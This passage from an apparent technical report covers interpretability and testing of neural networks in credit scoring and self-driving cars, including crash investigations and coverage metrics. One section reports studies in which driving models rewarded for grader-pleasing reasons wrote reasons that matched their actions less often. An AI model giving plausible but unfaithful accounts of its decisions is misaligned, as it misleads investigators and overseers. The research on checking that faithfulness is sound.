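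Rudin's practical advice still looks right for credit. A lender with a large portfolio can probably build a readable model with little loss of accuracy, and should at least try before defending a black box. A monotonic network is only partly transparent. On Rudin's spectrum, models with a constraint on direction are among the lightly constrained ones, far from full transparency, so Equifax's claim that monotonicity gives "full explainability" is too strong. Vision is a harder case. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy, but doesn't claim that a short list of rules could replace such a network.

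### Extracting rules from a finished network

To recover rules from an existing network, developers feed it many applicants' data and record its decisions. They fit a decision tree or a list of rules to those decisions rather than to the borrowers' repayment records. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as how accurately the readable model imitates the black box, in this case the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) adds that an explanation applies to a particular region of inputs and must be both simple and accurate there.

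The example network is small enough for an exact extraction. Solving for the point where the score reaches 0 gives three rules:

| Missed payments | Approve if debt is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 years' income |
| 1 | 1.25 years' income |
| 2 or more | 1 year's income |

These rules match the network's decision for every possible applicant and are easier to read than the nine weights. The exception for small debts is obvious from the last rule, which doesn't get stricter after the second missed payment. Rudin's argument allows for this case. The lender could now replace the network with the table, unless it also needs the scores.

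Larger networks rarely reduce to a few exact rules, so developers accept rules with high fidelity on a sample. A high score can hide what a reviewer is looking for. Suppose the lender used its original written rule as the explanation. That rule and the network give different decisions for four groups, including people with three or more missed payments and debts below one year's income. If only 5% of the sample belonged to those groups, the rule would have a fidelity of 95% and still miss the exception. Developers can reduce this risk by testing invented applicants with unusual combinations of details, but with hundreds of inputs they can't test every combination.

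### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the values inside a network. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something people can name, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features affect each other and the output.

A unit may be active whenever a cyclist appears and still have no effect on braking. Researchers therefore change the suspected part and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted and whether other behaviour stays the same. Deleting h2 from the example network was such a test. Only the decisions covered by the exception for small debts changed, which supports the claim that h2 produces that exception.

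Even so, h2 both cancels the penalty for further missed payments and reduces the penalty for each extra year's worth of income owed from 4 points to 3. In larger networks, a single unit can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sharing units lets a network represent more features than it has units, and this does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Researchers try to separate the features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. The second network only approximates that activity, so its fidelity is also in question.

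The best-known results concern language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas at an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

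In *Words in Motion* (2025), Tas and Wagner did similar work on networks that forecast how road users will move. They found directions in the hidden values that correspond to features such as speed, and changed the forecasts by adding to the values along those directions. This is good evidence that the networks use something like speed, but it doesn't explain why a car braked in a particular scene. Published work of this kind on credit networks is scarce, and the credit companies have concentrated on constraining their networks instead.

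### Would a recovered rule count as a trace?

Even if researchers proved that h2 produces the exception for small debts, they could not trace the exception to a requirement, because nobody wrote one. The lender could write one now, after checking how such borrowers repaid. The link between h2 and that requirement would then be useful, but it would cover only this exception.

Retraining can break the link between the exception and the second unit. Swapping h1 and h2 along with all their weights leaves every score the same, so the exception doesn't have to be in the second unit. A network trained from another random start might produce it with the first unit, spread it over several, or not have it at all. Retraining can also make extracted rules out of date. For example, raising the constant in the score from 3 to 4 changes the three debt limits from 1.75, 1.25 and 1 to 2, 1.5 and about 1.33.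 Developers can extract the rules again after every update, but they also have to review them again.

Constraints last longer because developers can impose them again on the next network. Tan argues that lenders must preserve monotonicity across model updates, citing 2011 US guidance that regulators have since replaced. The requirement "more missed payments must never raise the score" applies to every possible applicant under each new set of weights. It covers only the direction of the effect, so an updated network can still make different decisions about who gets a loan.

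An additive model without pair terms comes closest to a real trace. Its curves account for the entire score, and a reviewer can ask for a justification of each one. After retraining, the reviewer can compare the new curve for missed payments with the old one. The curve's shape still comes from training, but a person can sensibly approve it, which isn't possible for the weight on h2.

These constraints rely on inputs that have a clear meaning and, usually, on knowing whether a higher value should raise or lower the output. A single camera pixel meets neither condition. For example, there is no general rule that a brighter pixel should make a car brake harder. Developers can constrain later stages of a driving system that work with named quantities such as distance and speed, but a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path may not have such a stage.

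## Reacting to several hazards at once

Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the path of a self-driving car. A van is close behind, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. There is time either to brake hard or to swerve around the cyclist, and the software estimates these (invented) chances of a collision:

| Manoeuvre | Van hits the car from behind | Car hits the cyclist | Head-on collision |
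|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Swerve | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Each manoeuvre avoids one danger but exposes the car to another. Engineers can settle the choice in advance by ranking rules or writing a formula that adds up penalties, or leave it to a network trained on recorded driving.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method for ranking rules, which they developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a Boston company. Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. When engineers have ranked all the rules, the planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

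The formulas matter most when the car has to break a rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car exceeds it, so that a car that must speed does so as briefly as possible. For harm to people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid hitting someone would then still slow down as much as it could.

Suppose the top rule is "don't hit a cyclist", and the planner scores each manoeuvre by its chance of breaking that rule. Braking has a 1% chance and swerving has none, so the car swerves. It would swerve even if that carried a 50% chance of a head-on collision, because the lower rules play no part. An engineer could soften the top rule by counting any chance of 1% or less as compliance. Both manoeuvres would then pass, and a second rule against head-on collisions would make the car brake.

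People can also argue about the order of the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a car must hit either an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If the same ranking applied here, and the law blamed the van's driver for a rear collision, the planner would compare a 1% chance of being at fault with a 3% chance, and the car would brake. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulators to set such priorities after a public debate.

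### Adding up the costs

A cost planner multiplies the chance of each collision by a number for its severity and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. With severities of 1 for the rear collision and 10 for each of the others, the totals are:

```
brake hard:  0.10 * 1 + 0.01 * 10 = 0.2
swerve:      0.03 * 10            = 0.3
```

The car brakes, but it would swerve if the severity for the cyclist were above 20. A reviewer can ask who chose these severities, and why hitting an unprotected cyclist is rated as severe as a collision between two cars with airbags.

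Adding up rule violations can let many minor ones outweigh a serious one. Ranking the rules strictly prevents this, but it lets a tiny difference on the top rule override a large difference on a lower rule. Engineers can combine the two approaches by ranking the rules and using a weighted sum for those of equal rank, as Censi and colleagues allow.

Reviewers can read and dispute both designs, and they can trace the ranking or the severities to a person's decision. They cannot trace the chances of a collision in the same way, because these usually depend on trained networks that detect objects and predict how they will move. If the estimated chance of hitting the cyclist rose from 1% to 2.5%, braking would have a cost of 0.35 and the cost planner would swerve. The written formula would have worked as intended, and the change in a learned estimate would have caused the swerve.

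### A model that outputs only a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an end-to-end driving model from the chip company NVIDIA that outputs a path of 64 future positions and headings, ten for each second. If such a model swerved around the cyclist, its path would be a list of points leading into the other lane. The list wouldn't include the 3% or a severity, or show whether the van had affected the path.

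An investigator could remove the van from the recorded images and run the model again. If the car then braked, the van mattered in that scene. But this wouldn't reveal a general ranking of vans and cyclists, because the model may respond differently at another speed or with the cyclist a metre further away. Replaying the decision exactly also requires saving the model's weights, its inputs and the random starting numbers from which it builds each path.

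Developers do write down some trade-offs for training. In the last stage, Alpamayo-R1's reward for a path depends on how closely it matches a human driver's path, whether it hits anything and how jerky it is. The collision term is a yes or no, so hitting a cyclist reduces the reward as much as hitting a van. Even a more careful formula would only influence the weights, much as the loss function does in credit scoring, and the finished model could still balance the risks differently from the formula.

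### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
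| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It then treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would travel along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

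The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation counted as an emergency. A rule then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design didn't allow full braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

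The collision would probably have been unavoidable even without the delay. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from those limits suggests that the car needed to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. The sensors had detected the woman for more than five seconds, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown her crossing the road.

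Object classifiers are usually trained, so the unstable classification was probably the learned part of the cause. People had written the rules that discarded the positions, assumed movement along the lane and suppressed the braking. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's positions when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but a change to written rules could plausibly make an imperfect classifier much less dangerous.

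The software was only part of the cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

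Investigators could find the cause because the software passed named values from one stage to the next and logged them. They could see "bicycle" change to "unknown object" and the predicted movement disappear at the same moment, and they could match this to a rule in the design. The software had reported no fault. If the car had used an end-to-end model that recorded only images and paths, investigators would have seen that it failed to brake but would have needed experiments to find out why.

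### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned, explains that the car dragged the woman during a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The car was supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a crash, but its software hadn't detected her underneath. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software also failed to recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit her, and lost track of her after that first collision.

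Moving the car to a safer state after a crash was a deliberate policy. The tracking failure probably involved trained perception, but *Lessons* attributes it to limits in the programming and doesn't separate learned parts from written ones. As in Tempe, a different written rule could have limited the harm from a perception error. *Lessons* suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving.

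People made this cause harder to find. Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team had to work it out for themselves early the next morning. The company then failed to volunteer information about the dragging. It later published the technical analysis with some passages removed, so outsiders can't check every step as they can for Tempe.

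### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in already congested streets. Waymo paused the service and later began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

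Waymo chose the confirmation procedure out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The requests for confirmation did little harm until hundreds or thousands arrived together. Waymo hasn't said what triggers a request, but it could be a written condition, a trained network's estimate of its own uncertainty, or both. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the system treats every car as independent.

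Replaying one car's decision might therefore have shown nothing wrong. Waymo could find the cause because it had records of requests and response times across the fleet, though the public has only the company's account of them. *Lessons* also recommends remote confirmation after a crash like Cruise's. That rule is sensible for a rare emergency, but a company has to plan for a large part of its fleet needing an answer at once.

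### Models that write a reason first

Some end-to-end models now write a short explanation before they output a path, which might seem to restore what the bare path leaves out. Alpamayo-R1 does this in three steps:

1. It converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into lists of numbers.
2. A vision-language model, which works with both images and text, writes a reason. An example would be that the car should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane.
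3. A separate decoder produces the path. It receives the internal values for the images and the car's motion as well as those for the written reason.

Since the decoder also has access to the images, it can produce a sensible path while making little use of the reason.

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video clips paired with written reasons for the driver's actions. Human annotators wrote some of the reasons, and models such as GPT-5 wrote most. Both had access to what the driver did next, but they could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Nobody had asked the drivers, so the reasons are educated guesses about why they drove as they did.

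The annotation rules also favour the immediate cause over background conditions. In the invented case, "swerve left to avoid the cyclist" could be an acceptable reason, even though it leaves out the van and the oncoming car, without which there would have been no dilemma.

After this training, NVIDIA rewarded a small version of the model for different combinations of good behaviour. One reward came from another AI model, which graded the reasons from 0 to 5. A second reward depended on whether the action described in the reasons matched the path.

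| What NVIDIA rewarded | Grade for reasons | Share of reasons matching the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and a match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, a match and safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons made its reasons more convincing to the grader but less likely to match what the car would do. Adding the second reward fixed much of this mismatch. However, a match doesn't prove that the reason influenced the path. The model could derive each separately from the images, and they would agree whenever both were sensible. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between words and actions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

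### Does the stated reason drive the action?

The most direct way to test whether a driving model's stated reason affects its planned path is to change the reason and leave everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They replaced the decision in each model's own text with a different one, such as moving right instead of left, and measured how far the planned path shifted. They subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase, because any change of wording can move the path slightly. For comparison, they also measured how far the path shifted when they blanked the cameras.

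The table shows the results for the three models tested on the same set of real driving events. The first two columns give the shift as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Different decision in the text | Text deleted | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | under 1% | 71 of 155 |

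On a different dataset, rewriting the decision of the fourth model, ORION, had no more effect than a paraphrase.

AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, but changing the decision in the text has only a modest effect. The text and the path probably both follow from the same images. An engineer could therefore use the text to predict the car's direction but shouldn't assume that it explains the choice. Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to the meaning of its text, but its stated direction predicts which side the path ends on no better than chance.

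These tests may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are, for two reasons. The direction test uses only the end of the path, so a car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane may not count as having gone left. Blanking the cameras is also an extreme change to compare against. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about two metres on average. That is less than a quarter of the shift from blanking the cameras, but it could matter a great deal on a narrow street.

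Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object mentioned in a model's reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the models had detected it in the original images. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed roughly the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the causes in a scene. It separates objects that are affecting the car now, objects that could soon do so and objects that are merely visible. At a green light, these might be the light, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a parked car. The distinction matters when there are several hazards, because a description can mention them all without showing which would change the manoeuvre.

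The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, but the test marked as wrong any answer that the software couldn't parse. Across the models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with path accuracy (−0.1). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but driving well on this test did not guarantee good causal answers.

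Chembu and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5 on a single scene by giving it reasons that called for incompatible actions, and its path didn't change. Manalu and colleagues found that the reason had some effect on average over hundreds of scenes, so it may matter in some situations and not in others. An investigator would have to repeat the test on the scene in question.

There is evidence that training a model on written reasons improves its driving. In NVIDIA's simulations of 75 difficult scenes, the model trained with reasons left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version trained only on paths. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that writes a plan, examines its likely consequences and corrects it before driving. This improved the accuracy of its paths by up to 17.6%. But a network can learn to drive better from written reasons without relying on the reason it writes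 in a given scene. When Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, further training often improved the path even where the reason had stayed the same or become worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to keep its description of the scene, its reason and its path consistent with each other. By their own measure, its reasons were 18% more faithful than those of a model trained only to reduce path error. They acknowledge that even perfect consistency couldn't prove that the path depended on the reason. An accident investigator does best to treat a written reason as a lead. If the text mentions the cyclist, the investigator can remove the cyclist from the images and see whether the car still swerves.

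### What large developers use now

NVIDIA's newest model in this line is Alpamayo 2 Super. According to its *LLM Info* page, NVIDIA released the model's 34 billion parameters (weights) on 4 August 2026. NVIDIA presents it as a tool for development in the cloud, where it can write reasons for training data and help train smaller models that run in cars. NVIDIA says these reasons make decisions easier to understand and check. But a reason from the large model doesn't necessarily explain what a smaller one did. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model may inherit the better driving without the faithful reasoning.

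Developers have a motive to leave out the written reason because producing it slows the system down. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to process a scene, including 70 to write the reason. At 45 mph, the car travels about 1.4 metres in those 70 milliseconds.

For production cars, NVIDIA combines learned and conventional software, so like Waymo it doesn't rely on a single undivided network between the cameras and the steering. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end model does the main driving, and what NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack runs alongside it. According to a later NVIDIA post, this second system provides backup for sensing, planning and execution.

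A second system could catch a dangerous path without having to explain it. In the invented case, it could reject the swerve because of the oncoming car. But it might also reject braking because of the van, and engineers would then need a rule to decide which system prevails. Uber and Volvo faced a version of this problem before the Tempe crash. They had the Volvo's emergency braking switch off during automated driving, partly because the brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems.

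## What a test suite covers when the program is a network

Engineers test a system before release to find dangerous reactions, and they need a way to decide when they have tested enough. For written code, they rely partly on structural coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. A network can reach full coverage after one test, so researchers have looked for other things to count, both inside the network and among its inputs.

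### Coverage of written code

The lender's rule has two conditions, and either one leads to a refusal. A programmer could write it as a single decision:

```
if missed_payments >= 3 or debt > 1.5 * yearly_income:
    decision = "refuse"
else:
    decision = "approve"
```

A tutorial from NASA (2001) compares the main coverage measures on a decision of this form. Applied to the credit rule, they look like this:

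| Measure | What the tests must do | Applicants that are enough | A mistake they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | Produce both decisions | Only too many missed payments; neither problem | The programmer left out the debt condition |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true once and false once | Only too many missed payments; only too much debt | The rule refuses everybody |
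| Both of the above | Do both | Both problems; neither problem | The programmer wrote "and" instead of "or" |
| MC/DC | Show that each condition can change the decision by itself | Only too many missed payments; only too much debt; neither problem | The limit is 4 missed payments, and the test used 5 |

Statement coverage, the weakest measure, only requires the tests to run every line. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n. NASA found avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one decision. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aviation standard, required MC/DC only for Level A software.

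Engineers are supposed to write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage and explain any code the tests never ran. The lender's tests for missed payments use a debt of exactly one year's income, and its tests for the debt limit would use debts near one and a half years' income. None of these tests would run the stray line that approves anyone who owes less than one year's income, so the coverage report would list that line as never run, and a reviewer would ask why it was there.

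Full coverage doesn't prove that code is correct. It can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented or a wrong limit that the tests miss. But together with tests based on requirements, it gives engineers some confidence that the program contains no extra functions.

### One applicant covers the whole network

The example network is three lines of arithmetic with no branches, so scoring any applicant executes all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about aviation, where a single test case can give a network 100% structural coverage.

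An engineer could be stricter and treat each `max` as a branch, since it returns either the weighted sum or zero. Two applicants would then cover both outcomes of every branch: someone with no debt and no missed payments, for whom both hidden units are zero, and B, for whom both are above zero. Adding A would cover every activation pattern the network can have.

Even these three tests miss the exception for small debts. Someone who owes half a year's income and has missed ten payments has the same activation pattern as B, but the network approves that person and refuses B, because scores within a pattern can fall on either side of the threshold. Large networks can also have far too many patterns to test them all.

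### Counting active units

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the first coverage measure designed for networks. Researchers in this field call hidden units neurons, and neuron coverage is a simple fraction:

```
neuron coverage = units above a threshold in at least one test
                  / all hidden units
```

With a threshold of zero, A gives the example network 50% coverage, while B gives it 100%, as does someone with B's debt and two missed payments. The lender's original two tests, with two and three missed payments, would have revealed the stray line in the written rule, but they therefore reach 100% coverage on a network with a similar exception.

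In larger networks, the measure is harder to satisfy with a single input. For most of the systems tested in *DeepXplore*, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. However, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the units.

Researchers responded with finer measures. Multisection coverage records the range of values each unit took during training, divides it into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If h2 ranged from 0 to 8 in training and had four sections, B's value of 3 would cover the second. Boundary coverage counts units that go beyond their training range. The applicant with ten missed payments gives h2 a value of 16.5, so including that applicant would increase boundary coverage. An applicant with the same debt and three missed payments also benefits from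 the exception, but would not increase boundary coverage because h2 would be 2.5, which is within its training range.

### Adapting MC/DC

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted MC/DC by treating a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover this pair if, from one test to the other, the first unit switches on or off, the second unit also switches, and no other unit in the first unit's layer does.

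In the example network, the lender's decision can stand in for the second unit. Applicants A and B then cover h2 because h2 is off for A and on for B, h1 is on for both, and the decision changes from approval to refusal. But h2 didn't cause the refusal, since it added 3 points to B's score. The rise in h1 from 1 to 3 took away 4. A hidden unit that stays on can still change by any amount, unlike a condition in written code, which has the same effect in both tests if it stays true.

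Two more applicants without missed payments, one with no debt and one with debts equal to two years' income, cover h1. These four applicants achieve full coverage without testing the exception. Sun and colleagues add three variants that also count large changes in a unit's value, but testers must decide how large a change must be.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to look for inputs unlike any the network saw in training. The software records the values of the hidden units for every training example, then measures how far a new input's values are from them. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version that estimates how likely the new values are, given those from training. A test suite gets high "surprise coverage" if its inputs range from familiar to very unfamiliar.

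B's hidden values are (3, 3). The applicant with half a year's debt and ten missed payments has hidden values of (9, 16.5), a straight-line distance of 14.8 from B's. If B were the nearest past borrower, a tester would have good reason to examine the applicant's case. With three missed payments instead of ten, the applicant's values are (2, 2.5), only 1.1 from B's, but the network approves this applicant and refuses B. Testers can therefore use distance to find unfamiliar cases, but the network can still make a surprising decision on a case that looks familiar.

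### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives the main reason to expect greater coverage to help find errors: states that a network rarely enters on familiar inputs are more likely to coincide with errors on unfamiliar ones. Early results looked encouraging. *DeepXplore* found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a steering network turned left for one image but right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

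However, the software was also searching for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, and that search could have found the errors without using coverage. Sun and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt, because their software deliberately looked for pairs of inputs that were close together. Between 2% and 21% of the test pairs they generated for ten small networks were adversarial examples, meaning that a tiny change to the input changed the network's answer. The percentage depended on the network and on which of their four measures guided the search. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such searches, not high coverage, probably explain the faults researchers had reported.

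*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults. The researchers took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term to increase neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer cars. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also correlated with less natural images in 44 of 64 results. These correlations don't establish cause, and the researchers don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

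Newer measures also have problems. NLC, a prominent one from 2023, avoids arbitrary thresholds by using the variance and covariance of the units' values. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with values of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. The designers of NLC proposed ignoring any test that lowers the result, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order lowered it by as much as 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

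In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They altered texts slightly in two ways, one that made the model change its answer and one that didn't. Both kinds of new text raised coverage, but the ones that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more. Most of the gain came from adding new text of any kind. The measures were better at recognising variety. They correctly reflected how widely a test suite was spread in 26 of 33 set-ups, and how evenly it covered the categories in 30.

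So an engineer can reasonably use these measures as a rough check that a test suite is varied, but high coverage doesn't show that a network has few faults left. The evidence against the measures is narrower than it looks, because most of these experiments count only adversarial examples as faults. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary and borderline inputs matter at least as much. The applicant with small debts and three missed payments is an ordinary input, and these studies don't establish whether coverage helps to find faults on such inputs.

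### Combining hazards

Engineers can also measure how much of the range of possible inputs they have tested. Suppose they describe a driving scene with twelve factors, such as rain, glare, the cyclist's speed and the distance to the van behind, and divide each into five levels. That gives 5^12 = 244,140,625 combinations. At one simulated scene per second, testing them all would take more than seven years.

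Engineers can use fewer tests by covering every pair of levels, so that heavy rain occurs at least once with each level of glare, each cyclist speed and so on. Any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, and each test can include only one of them, so this takes at least 25 tests. Twelve factors need somewhat more, because 25 tests can cover all the pairs for at most six five-level factors. Covering all triples takes at least 125 tests. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array.

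The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evidence that this works for ordinary software. It found that one or two factors caused most recorded failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In one of its two-factor examples, a program fails only when the variable "altitude" is 0 and "volume" is below 2.2. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures across thousands of reports involved six factors or fewer. If no failure in a program needs more than six, testing every combination of six is in a sense as good as testing everything. An older NIST page, based on six studies, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

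The way people write code may explain this pattern. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, compares failure data with 7,685 `if` and `while` expressions from avionics software and finds that the number of factors in a fault is distributed much like the number of conditions in a branch. Programmers rarely combine many conditions in one expression. In NASA's count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five avionics units, 81% had one condition and 11% had two.

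A network has no such branches, and each hidden unit can combine every input. B's debt and missed payments, for instance, are each harmless alone but together lead to a refusal. A network that passes a test on each hazard alone may therefore still fail when it faces both.

Testing all pairs doesn't settle what happens with three hazards either. Suppose each hazard below is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the car reacts safely when the score is above 0:

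```
h = max(0, rain + glare + cyclist - 2)
score = 1 - 2*h
```

The score is 1 with any one or two hazards, but −1 with all three. Four tests can cover every combination of presence and absence for any two hazards: one test with no hazards, and one for each of the three ways to have exactly two. The car passes all four tests but fails when rain, glare and a cyclist occur together. With twelve hazards, a single unit that subtracts 11 instead of 2 would cause a failure only when all twelve were present. A programmer would have to write out twelve conditions to get the same effect.

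That is possible, but it may be uncommon in trained networks. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested four image classifiers and one text classifier with combinations of disturbances such as blur, contrast and scaling. If two disturbances act independently, a network that is 90% accurate with one and 80% accurate with the other should be 72% accurate with both. Disturbances often don't act independently, so Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results for single disturbances and pairs, and used it to predict accuracy with three or four. Its aggregate error was below 7%.

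This suggests that larger combinations often behave predictably on average. That is less reassuring for driving, where engineers look for the rare scene that leads to a collision, and an error of a few percentage points in average accuracy could easily hide one. When all three disturbances were in the upper half of their range, the error reached 10.9 percentage points for one classifier. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when three disturbances interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal, and they suggest also running some three-way tests. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) similarly recommends adding random tests to a covering array.

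### Covering the operational design domain

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developers intend it to work in. For a car, these might include certain road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Collins Aerospace had to describe this domain for its altitude network when it approached the FAA.

Developers can turn this description into a checklist of scenarios. They divide each condition into levels, remove combinations that can't occur and count how many of the rest appear in their tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of a chosen size that a dataset contains. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting and five of road make 60 combinations. If 50 can occur and the tests include 45 of those, coverage is 90%.

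Scenario coverage is useful because reviewers can read the checklist and argue about it. They can see that nobody has tested snow at night on a rural road, but they can do little with knowing that unit 4,012 has never been active. They can also trace tests to items on the checklist, even though they can't trace the weights to anything.

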